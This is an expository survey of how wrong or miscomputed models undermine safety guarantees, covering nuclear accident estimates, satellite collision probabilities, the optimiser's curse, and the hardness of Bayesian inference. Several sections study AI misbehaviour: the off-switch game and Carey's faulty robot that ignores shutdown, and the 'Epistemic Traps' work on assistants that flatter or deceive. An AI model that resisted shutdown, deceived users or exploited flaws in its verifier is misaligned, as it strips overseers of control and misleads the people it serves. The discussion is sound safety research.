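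In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses the accident to illustrate how an assumption of independence can fail. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Raju's calculation is deliberately naive, and real assessments allow for some shared causes of failure, but analysts can include only the causes they think of.

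After Fukushima, several researchers compared the computed frequencies with the actual record. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, responded for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Together with the manufacturers' figures that Raju cites, their report gives the following picture:

| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
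|---|---|
| Computed by manufacturers for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| Computed for operating US reactors | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000; average about 1 in 20,000 |
| Observed worldwide, by various counts | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 |
| Observed in US light-water reactors (one accident) | About 1 in 3,300; 90% range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 |

Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 10 million reactor-years, we would expect 0.0015 accidents over that period. Even counting Fukushima as one accident instead of three, Raju calculates that the chance of the true frequency being that low is about 4 in a trillion trillion. He also finds that large improvements in safety over time, or large differences between regions, would not reconcile the manufacturers'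 figures with the accident record.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because the manufacturers' figures describe new designs and the accidents happened at older reactors. A fairer comparison is the average computed for operating US reactors, which is one in 20,000. At that rate, the world's reactors would be expected to have had about 0.8 accidents over the same period, and the observed number is still eight to ten times that.

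Siu and colleagues object that worldwide counts treat all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's design differed greatly from American designs, sites face different hazards, and operators have made many changes after past accidents. The highest estimate, one in 500, covers only certain boiling-water reactors and treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events. Siu and colleagues conclude that such statistics are too coarse for regulatory decisions.

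The US record alone cannot settle the dispute. If the true frequency were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years would be roughly 17%. The single accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, is therefore compatible with both the computed average and a frequency many times higher.

The models do better where data are plentiful. Siu and colleagues report that computed and observed reliability agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of safety system compared, and that limited operating experience hindered the fifth comparison. Experts' early guesses about how often accidents would begin turned out to be too high. The overall estimate is weaker because it depends on rare combinations of failures and on the list of scenarios being complete.

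In past assessments, the upper and lower estimates typically differ by a factor of ten or more. Siu and colleagues explain that this range usually reflects uncertainty about the numbers entered into the model and leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure and about missing scenarios. A narrow range therefore doesn't show that the total is right.

Regulators respond by relying less on the total computed risk. They often ask how much a proposed change to a plant would alter that risk. Many of the model's errors affect the figures before and after the change in the same way, so the difference is less sensitive to them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also does not base decisions on computed risk alone. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, find the method weakest at measuring the overall level of risk and recommend combining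 it with statistics from experience. Even Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the computed risk and those statistics can prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

### Satellites and false confidence

Warnings about satellite collisions reveal a second fault, which can occur even when the model is correct. When tracking data suggest that two objects will pass close to each other, operators calculate the probability of a collision. They combine the objects' sizes into one radius R, estimate the distance D by which they will miss, and represent tracking errors by a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. When R is small compared with σ, the probability is approximately

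P(collision) ≈ R² / (2σ²) × exp( −D² / (2σ²) )

For a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 100 metres, the results are:

| Position error σ | Probability of collision | *p*-value for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.0000009 | 0.00004 |
| 50 m | 0.0027 | 0.20 |
| 71 m | 0.0037 | 0.45 |
| 200 m | 0.0011 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.996 |

The computed risk rises as the error grows to about 71 metres, then falls as the error grows further. Operators commonly consider moving a satellite when the probability reaches 0.0001, so an operator with an error of 50 metres would act and one with an error of 1,000 metres would not. With errors above about 700 metres, the probability stays below the threshold even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

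A large position error lowers the calculated chance of a collision between two satellites because it spreads their possible positions over a wide area, and only a tiny part of that area corresponds to a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) call this "false confidence" in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. If the position error is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the calculation gives at least a 99.5% chance that they will not collide, whatever the tracking data show.

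Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. NASA treated a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius, and 65% when it is 20 times. Once the error exceeds about 34 times the radius, it would flag none. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that is an error of about 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

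Balch and colleagues generalise the problem in their false confidence theorem. Any posterior with an ordinary continuous density will, with high probability, strongly support some false statement. The proof takes a region around the true value so small that the posterior assigns it almost no probability. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, yet the posterior makes it nearly certain. Because the region can be as small as one likes, the theorem does not show that any particular statement of interest is affected. Balch and colleagues accept that people have to check this case by case. For satellites, the statement "there will be no collision" is affected.

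*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) reproduced the effect in a simpler simulation of two satellites that were only just on a collision course. As the noise increased, the Bayesian calculation gave a higher probability that they would miss. Another method, designed to have correct coverage in repeated use, gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of cases.

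All of this can happen even when the sensor model and the arithmetic are correct. It is less clear whether the prior is at fault. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman show that the standard formula implicitly assumes that all miss positions are equally likely before tracking, and warn that it may therefore misstate the long-run frequency of collisions. But even a prior that matched real frequencies would produce the same decline, because very poor data leave the posterior close to the prior, which is low because collisions are rare.

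A low collision probability for a satellite can mean either that good data have ruled out a collision or that the data contain very little information. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, illustrate this with two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not next to each other. That estimate is reasonable, but it was made without finding out where the cars are.

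The dispute is partly about which error rate matters. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,000 predictions for a direct hit, with a combined radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres. In 2% of them the computed probability was below 0.0001, so an operator using that threshold would have dismissed one collision in 50. The share of dismissed encounters that end in a collision is much lower. If one close approach in a million would end in a collision without intervention, missing 2% of those collisions leaves a risk of two in 100 million per approach. That risk may be acceptable to an operator planning a budget, but the 2% miss rate matters more to someone who wants the warning system to catch collisions.

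A guardrail with a fixed threshold has the same problem. If harm occurs only when an unknown quantity falls within a narrow range, greater uncertainty about that quantity can lower the estimated risk enough for the action to pass. The guardrail needs a way to distinguish evidence that an action is safe from a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

One option is to let the degrees of belief in "collision" and "no collision" add up to less than one. Poor data can then leave both low, whereas in ordinary probability, lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Balch and colleagues suggest a practical rule based on this idea, in which operators draw an uncertainty region around each satellite and move one of the satellites if the regions overlap. This caps the chance of missing a real collision at a level the operators choose.

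Carpenter and colleagues prefer the *p*-value in the last column of the table. It is the probability, assuming the objects are going to collide, that tracking errors would produce a prediction at least as far from a collision as the one observed. It rises steadily as the data get worse. At 1,000 metres it is 0.996, which means that the data give no reason to rule out a collision, not that one is likely. In tests based on 19,317 real encounters, the *p*-value separated artificial hits from artificial misses better than the collision probability did.

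These alternatives produce more false alarms. Hejduk and colleagues defend the existing practice of treating a low probability the same way whether the data are good or poor. They want positive evidence of danger before recommending a manoeuvre, because every manoeuvre interrupts a satellite's work and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They also found that the main proposals for handling poor data would add considerably to operators' workload. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) add that many proposed alternatives are worked out only in theory, without addressing the practical problems of adopting them.

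## What happens when a system plans with a wrong model?

A wrong model does more damage when a system uses it to choose actions than when people only read its predictions. Errors in a set of forecasts can fall in both directions and partly cancel out. A planner picks whichever of many possible actions has the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick one that the model overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

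Suppose the roadside robot can choose between 100 routes, each with a true collision risk of one in 500, twice the permitted one in 1,000. The model's estimates are right on average, but each is off by an independent random factor, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If the verifier checks a randomly chosen route, it wrongly approves that route about 16% of the time. If the planner first picks the route with the lowest estimated risk, that route almost always passes, with a typical estimate of about one in 2,800.

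Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three averages 0.85. The gap grows with the number of options:

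| Options compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | How much safer the chosen route typically looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No safer |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 29 times |

These figures are for equally good options with independent errors. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values differ more. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that picking the highest estimate can still be a good way to choose, even though that estimate is too high. But the overestimate matters for a safety guarantee, because the verifier compares the estimate with a limit.

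Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. If the routes' true risks vary as much as the model's errors do, the planner should move each estimate halfway towards the average risk across routes. The chosen route's true risk then matches its adjusted estimate on average. A posterior already includes this adjustment, which is an advantage of planning with one, but the adjustment is wrong if the prior or likelihood is misspecified.

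*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a model that fits its data well leads to a very bad decision. In a simplified version, a treatment's benefit rises in proportion to the dose up to 99% of the maximum dose, then drops steeply to zero. A straight line fitted to data from evenly spread doses has a typical error of only about 6% of the greatest benefit, but it implies that the maximum dose is best, when the real benefit there is zero. More data doesn't help, and a second straight line fitted to fresh data leads to the same choice. A separate verifier therefore offers little protection if its model shares the planner's assumptions.

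Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations to improve their chances of finding work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate, yet the usual method of evaluation reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes, based on similar methods, ranged from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that those gains were false, and one of the teams that published them has since produced estimates that do not rely on a model. Bastani and colleagues note that overestimation may be worse with simple statistical models than with black-box ones, so making a model explicit does not by itself prevent the problem.

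### How planners exploit a model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan or practise. If the model is wrong, the system can favour actions that score well only because of the model's errors. Researchers call this problem model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the field's central vulnerability.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how further rounds of planning affected success with neural world models. One task was to reach a goal by moving through a door in a wall. In each round, the planner drew 300 sequences of actions and used the 30 with the best predicted results to guide the next round. The researchers tested the current plan in a simulator after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model's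 predicted results kept improving.

This problem was serious in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, where the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. Scores based on the model's own predictions barely distinguished the failed plans from the successful ones. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced this failure rate from 52% to 37% on the wall task, but made no difference on a task with a robot arm.

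An explicit model can mislead a planner in the same way. Suppose the robot can cross here in fog after two silent sensor readings, or go to a pedestrian crossing where the risk is one in 1,000. Its model has the correct risk for the pedestrian crossing but ignores the fog, so it puts the risk of crossing here at one in 4,000 when the true figure is one in 170. The planner therefore chooses to cross here, which is almost six times as dangerous as using the pedestrian crossing.

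*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies, so that π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model. The paper proves that, for large enough sets of policies, a model avoids this only if it ranks all the policies correctly, or if they are all equally good either in reality or according to the model. This makes some reversals practically inevitable, but they may be too small to matter, and a planner may never encounter them.

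### Pessimism, penalties and short horizons

One reply is to penalise actions whose results the model cannot predict well. *MOPO* (2020) does this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

If the penalty weight λ is 1, an action with a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 9, so the planner chooses a familiar action that scores 10 instead. *MOReL* (2020) is stricter. When uncertainty passes a threshold, its model ends the episode with a low reward, so the planner learns to stay where the data are good.

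Both methods have a proof that the system will do at least as well in reality as the pessimistic model predicts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the proof requires the uncertainty estimate to be at least as large as the model's actual error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. If all the models learn the same mistake, their predictions match and the penalty disappears. The cautious guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.5 has the same weakness when every theory on its list assumes clear weather.

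A second reply is to plan only a few steps ahead. By the earlier bound, a model error of up to 0.001 per step can shift a plan's estimated risk by about 0.01 over ten steps and by 0.63 over 1,000. A ten-step plan is therefore safer than another if its estimated risk is more than 0.02 lower, but no difference in estimated risk can settle which of two 1,000-step plans is safer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" of this kind, within which the model cannot reverse any large difference between policies.

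Experiments provide encouraging but mixed evidence for short horizons. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging task, probably because its planner looked a short way ahead and replanned at every step. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted returns exceeded actual ones by about 2.1 points with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 with 30. But the gap was similar for every planner, so most of it probably came from how the researchers trained the model's value estimates. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MOPO works best with short imagined sequences, and that MOReL can use longer ones only after extensive tuning of its pessimism.

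A system with a short planning horizon also ignores any danger beyond it. A robot that plans two steps ahead may enter a tunnel without considering whether it can get out before a train comes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) favours long-horizon Bayesian planning over deliberate pessimism, but such planning again depends on having the right hypotheses.

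Tian and colleagues offer a third reply. They trained a small network to infer which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next, and penalised the planner when its actions differed from the network's answer. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. Part of the underlying fault was that position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. Retraining the model on corrected labels gave 82%. The network is itself a learned model that the planner optimises against, so the penalty reduces exploitation but does not rule it out.

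### The off-switch game

The most cautious policy may be to let a person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes as a game Russell's argument that a machine unsure of its goals has a reason to defer. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person, who knows the action's value, either allows the action or switches the robot off.

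Suppose the robot gives the action a value of +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 6 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is worth 2 more than acting on average, because it avoids a loss of 10 in a fifth of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person never has a lower expected value than the alternatives. Its expected value is strictly higher if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

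If the robot's prior rules out the bad case, acting and deferring are both worth 10. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *q*, the value of deferring falls to 10 − 10*q*, so the robot does better by acting whenever *q* is above zero. With the original beliefs, deferring is worth 8 − 10*q*, and the robot still defers if *q* is below 0.2.

A robot is sometimes right to override people, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to arbitrary beliefs and forms of human irrationality. Neither result protects against a robot whose beliefs are wrong, and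 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work.

### Carey's objection

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot that plans with a wrong model in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it calculates the two possible values as 2 and 54.

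The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the person wants, but both values it considers possible are higher than 1, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. The faulty robot also ignores a shutdown instruction, because it values being off at 0.

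Forcing the robot to obey the instruction raises the average result to 0.9, because the person can tell it to take the safe option and shut it down if it disobeys. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, the average becomes negative again. Carey also considers giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

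Smitha Milli and colleagues suggest another possible safeguard, a trial period in which the robot obeys every instruction and tests whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot continues to obey. Carey points out that this safeguard fails if the model treats two different actions as one. The model's predictions then look perfect, but the robot may carry out the worse action every time.

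Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they are not evidence of how often such errors occur. But they show that uncertainty about goals makes a machine correctable only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts this conclusion. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a different obstacle, in which a person's action fits two goals equally well, so the robot cannot be certain from it which goal is the true one. Its basic result assumes that the true goal is among the robot's hypotheses, so it does not answer Carey's argument.

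Carey suggests a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. People could check such a module much more easily than a complete world model. The rest of the system must also have no reason to disable the module. Carey considers this feasible but does not show how to achieve it.

### Epistemic traps

In Carey's example the fault is there from the start, but a system that learns from its own actions can also collect data that sustain a wrong belief. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that flattery, fabrication and deception by AI systems can be stable, rational responses to a misspecified model.

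They use the Berk–Nash equilibrium, which the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. An action is an equilibrium if it looks best under the hypothesis that is closest, in the Kullback–Leibler sense, to the data an agent collects by repeatedly taking that action.

Suppose an assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Agreeing wins approval 70% of the time and correcting wins it 90% of the time. But the assistant's model has only one parameter, θ, with agreeing winning approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. These probabilities must sum to 1, so the model cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

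| Assistant's habit | Approval it observes | Best-fitting θ | Predicted approval for agreeing | Predicted approval for correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 70% | 0.7 | 70% | 30% |
| Always corrects | 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

Either habit confirms itself, so an assistant that starts by agreeing never discovers that correcting would work better. If both actions usually fail, trying one makes the other look better, so the assistant alternates between them. Esponda and Pouzo's broader concept of rationalisability covers both these cycles and equilibria. Xu and colleagues prove that in this model correcting is the only lasting behaviour if correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing does so less than half the time. Otherwise, agreeing can persist.

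The baseline for comparison is an agent that already knows both approval rates and picks the higher one. This exaggerates the effect of misspecification, because an agent with a correct model could also keep agreeing if it never tried anything else.

The second theorem concerns deception. Suppose honesty is worth 10, successful deception 100, and getting caught −100. Deception pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent whose model allows only chances between 0 and 10% will keep deceiving even if it gets caught 90% of the time, because 10% is the closest its model can get to the true rate. If the model allows only chances above 45%, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides of 45%, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception remains rationalisable because an honest agent never learns the true risk.

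The proofs cover these small models, with two actions and one unknown parameter. The evidence about real AI systems comes from simulations with six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each run, a model with fixed weights made 50 choices, each time seeing the results of its last ten. The models' behaviour broadly matched the predictions, including frequent switching when both actions usually failed. But a simple rule of repeating whatever succeeded and switching after a failure would produce a similar pattern. In the deception experiment, the prompt set the models' beliefs, so a model that ignored repeated failures may just have been following its instructions. The experiments do not show that training gives language models the one-parameter view of users that the theorem assumes.

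Xu and colleagues make two criticisms of guaranteed safe AI. The first, which Dalrymple and colleagues already accept, is that a policy can pass verification in a wrong model and still be catastrophic. The second is that verifying a fixed policy does not show how a system will eventually behave if it keeps learning. Xu and colleagues would call a system safe only if all its rationalisable actions are safe. But working out which actions are rationalisable generally requires knowing how the real world responds to each one, which the verifier does not know.

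Their preferred solution is to build the agent so that it cannot dangerously underestimate risk, for example by setting a minimum for its risk estimates. This removes the need to know the true risk, but it makes the model wrong on purpose. If the roadside robot could never estimate the risk of a crossing at less than one in 500, it would never meet a limit of one in 1,000 and would stay at the kerb even when the road was empty.

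## Does the computer calculate what the model implies?

Even a correct model can lead to a wrong decision if the computer miscalculates what the model implies. Calculating the roadside robot's first posterior took a single division. But a model with 50 yes-or-no variables has about 10¹⁵ combinations of values, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 13 days to add up the probabilities of those that end in a collision. With 100 variables, it would need about 40 trillion years. Real systems therefore use shortcuts. A few are exact but suit only certain models, and the rest are approximations, which are often least accurate for rare events.

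### Why exact answers are hard

The exact shortcuts take advantage of missing arrows. In a chain of 100 variables, each depending only on the one before, a program can eliminate the variables one at a time and finish in a few hundred operations. In networks with more connections, it has to combine more variables at once, and the largest number it must combine is roughly the network's treewidth plus one. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that the standard exact method takes time proportional to the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. For 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, the program needs tables with about 200,000 entries in total. With a treewidth of 60, a single table would have about two billion billion entries.

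In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every network. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that a Bayesian network can encode any satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Suppose a machine has 50 parts, each independently as likely to work as to fail, and an accident happens only if the parts meet every condition on a long list, such as "the brake has failed or the camera is working". The probability of an accident is the number of combinations that meet every condition, divided by 2⁵⁰. This probability is above zero exactly when at least one such combination exists, so a program that computed it would also solve the SAT problem.

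A fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Inference seems even harder, because it requires counting the combinations rather than just finding one.

The certificates that let people check a verifier's result have the same problem. A certificate with one number for each state would have about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 yes-or-no variables, unless the model's structure allowed a compact formula.

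Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation with a guaranteed error is hard too. Even a program that could estimate any posterior probability only to within 0.49 would be enough to solve the puzzle about the 50 parts. An investigator tells the program that an accident has happened and asks for the probability that the first part was working. If the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0.01, so at least one accident-causing combination has that part working. Otherwise the true probability is at most 0.99, so at least one has it broken. The investigator adds that state of the first part to the program's input and asks about the second part. After 50 questions the investigator has a complete combination, which is easy to check. If it doesn't cause an accident, no combination does.

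Dagum and Luby showed that, under a similar assumption, programs that use random numbers and may occasionally fail face the same obstacle. The difficulty comes from having to account for evidence. Without evidence, a program can run the model forwards many times and count the accidents. That gives a small absolute error, but estimating a risk of one in a million to within about 10% takes around 100 million runs.

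In 1997 Dagum and Luby found an important exception, an efficient method for networks in which no variable depends too sharply on the variables that point to it. Huggins explains that the method requires the ratio between the highest and lowest probability of each value to be moderate. The robot's sensor qualifies, since an alarm is only 18 times as likely with a car as without one. The collision variable doesn't, because the probability of a collision is 0.2 when the robot crosses in front of a car and exactly zero on an empty road. Physical laws and strict rules also push probabilities towards 0 or 1, so many safety models probably fall outside the exception.

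### What changed in October 2026

Kwisthout and colleagues investigated whether any property other than low treewidth could make inference fast. They proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no program that accepts arbitrary networks can do inference in polynomial time on those with high treewidth. The hypothesis is that any method for solving 3-SAT, the version of the puzzle in which each condition mentions three variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for *n* variables, where *c* is a fixed number above zero.

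In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

2^O( n × log log n / √(log n) )

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which inference requires, and so does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

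The treewidth theorem's conclusion has therefore lost its support. It may still be true, since Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences. Kwisthout and colleagues noted in 2010 that their assumption was stronger than P ≠ NP, and that a method for 3-SAT could refute it without affecting that conjecture.

A related theorem has stronger support. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha proved that, for models with only yes-or-no variables, no family of graphs with ever-growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. Their main proof assumes a somewhat stronger form of P ≠ NP and a hypothesis about graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. They also gave sharper versions, but these relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and have lost that support. The results of Cooper and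 of Dagum and Luby never used that hypothesis, so they are unaffected, and P versus NP is still open.

The new algorithm will not speed up a world model. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the SAT solvers engineers already use.

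Those solvers are a reason not to overinterpret the hardness theorems. Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. The theorems rule out a method that is fast and accurate for every network. A designer may still find a method that is fast and accurate for a particular network, but has to show that it is.

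### Variational inference and rare events

The textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* (artint.info) sorts approximate methods by what they guarantee. Some return upper and lower bounds on the exact probability, which suits a verifier well. Suppose a program has worked through cases that make up 99.95% of the total probability, and the cases that end in a collision make up 0.02% of the total. Even if every remaining case ends in a collision, the risk cannot exceed 0.07%, so the robot meets a safety limit of 0.1%. Many sampling methods guarantee only that the error is probably small. Variational inference offers neither guarantee, and the chapter describes it as a best effort.

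Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. Active-inference agents typically rely on it. The mean-field version treats the latent variables as independent of one another. Suppose the robot is unsure of an approaching car's speed and distance. The two errors follow a normal distribution, each with a variance of 1 in suitable units, and have a correlation of 0.9. The best mean-field approximation then compares with the exact posterior as follows:

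| Quantity | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each error | 1 | 0.19 |
| Variance of their sum | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Variance of their difference | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Probability that the speed error exceeds 3 | 0.0013 | 0.000000000003 |

In the last row, the computed probability of danger is three in a trillion, but the correct figure is about one in 740. The computed figure is more than 400 million times too low, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the data.

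The mistake comes from how the method measures closeness. It minimises Σ q × ln(q/p), where p is the posterior and q is the approximation. This sum becomes very large if q gives weight to values that are nearly impossible under p, but hardly grows if q leaves out values that p allows. The posterior here is a narrow diagonal band, because high values of one error go with high values of the other. An approximation with independent variables cannot follow the diagonal, so it shrinks until it fits inside the band. The figure of 0.19 is 1 − 0.9², the variance each error would have if the robot knew the other.

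*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proved that this approximation always understates the variance of each variable when the true distribution is normal and its variables are correlated. Multiplying every variance by a correction factor doesn't solve the problem, because in the example the factor that corrects the individual variances would make the variance of the difference ten times too large. The title of *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) says that the approximation can also overstate the variance of predictions.

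Designers can remove the error in this example by letting the approximation include correlations, but the approximation may still have the wrong shape. *Variational inference via radial transport* (2026) describes a test on a posterior far from normal, in which one variable had a probability of about 0.317 of lying more than 2 from zero. Standard Gaussian variational inference estimated this probability as zero. A correction to the shape brought the estimate much closer to the true value.

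*From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) derives limits on the error for extreme events under one more flexible method. These limits depend on assumptions about how quickly the posterior's tails fall away, which a safety analyst may have no independent way to verify.

### Sampling can miss the dangerous case

Markov chain Monte Carlo instead moves at random through the possible values of the latent variables, following a rule that makes it spend more time where the posterior is higher. The share of time it spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability as the run gets longer, but a real program has to stop at some point, when the two may still differ.

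Suppose the robot's radar picks up a faint echo that has a 0.95 probability of coming from something almost stationary, moving at about a metre per second or less, and a 0.05 probability of coming from a car moving at about 20 metres per second. The probability of a collision if the robot crosses is 0.0005 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the true risk is about 0.02.

A sampler that starts near zero and changes the speed by about one metre per second at a time has to pass through 10 metres per second to find the car. The posterior at that speed is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at its peak, so in practice the sampler never gets past it. After a million steps, its estimate of the risk is 0.0005, which is half the robot's limit and about 40 times too low, and running more steps makes the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

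Running several samplers from widely separated starting points can reveal the second explanation, because their answers then differ. But it doesn't show how probable that explanation is. If half the samplers start near 20 metres per second, half will stay there, although the correct share is one in 20. Separate peaks are not unusual, since even the thrown-ball example by Deistler and colleagues had two.

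Importance sampling avoids wandering. The program draws samples from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and gives each one a weight equal to its posterior density divided by its density under the proposal. A few samples can end up with almost all the weight. Suppose the posterior is a standard normal distribution in every variable and the proposal is centred correctly but 1.5 times as wide. That is a good match for one variable, but the small mismatches multiply:

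| Latent variables | How many exact samples 10,000 weighted ones are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 250 |
| 50 | 1 |

The program can detect this kind of failure because the weights are uneven. It gets no such warning when the proposal misses the danger altogether. If the robot draws 10,000 speeds from a distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, practically every sample has the same weight, so the calculation looks perfect, but the estimated risk is again 0.0005.

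### Faults in the software

All these errors occur in programs that run as intended, but inference programs also contain bugs. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems*, Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) studied 118 reported bugs in the systems Stan, Edward and Pyro. They then built a tool that generates models and data, runs them through each system and checks for crashes or inaccurate answers. The tool found 67 new bugs, and developers accepted 51 of the fixes, including some to the general machine-learning libraries that these systems use.

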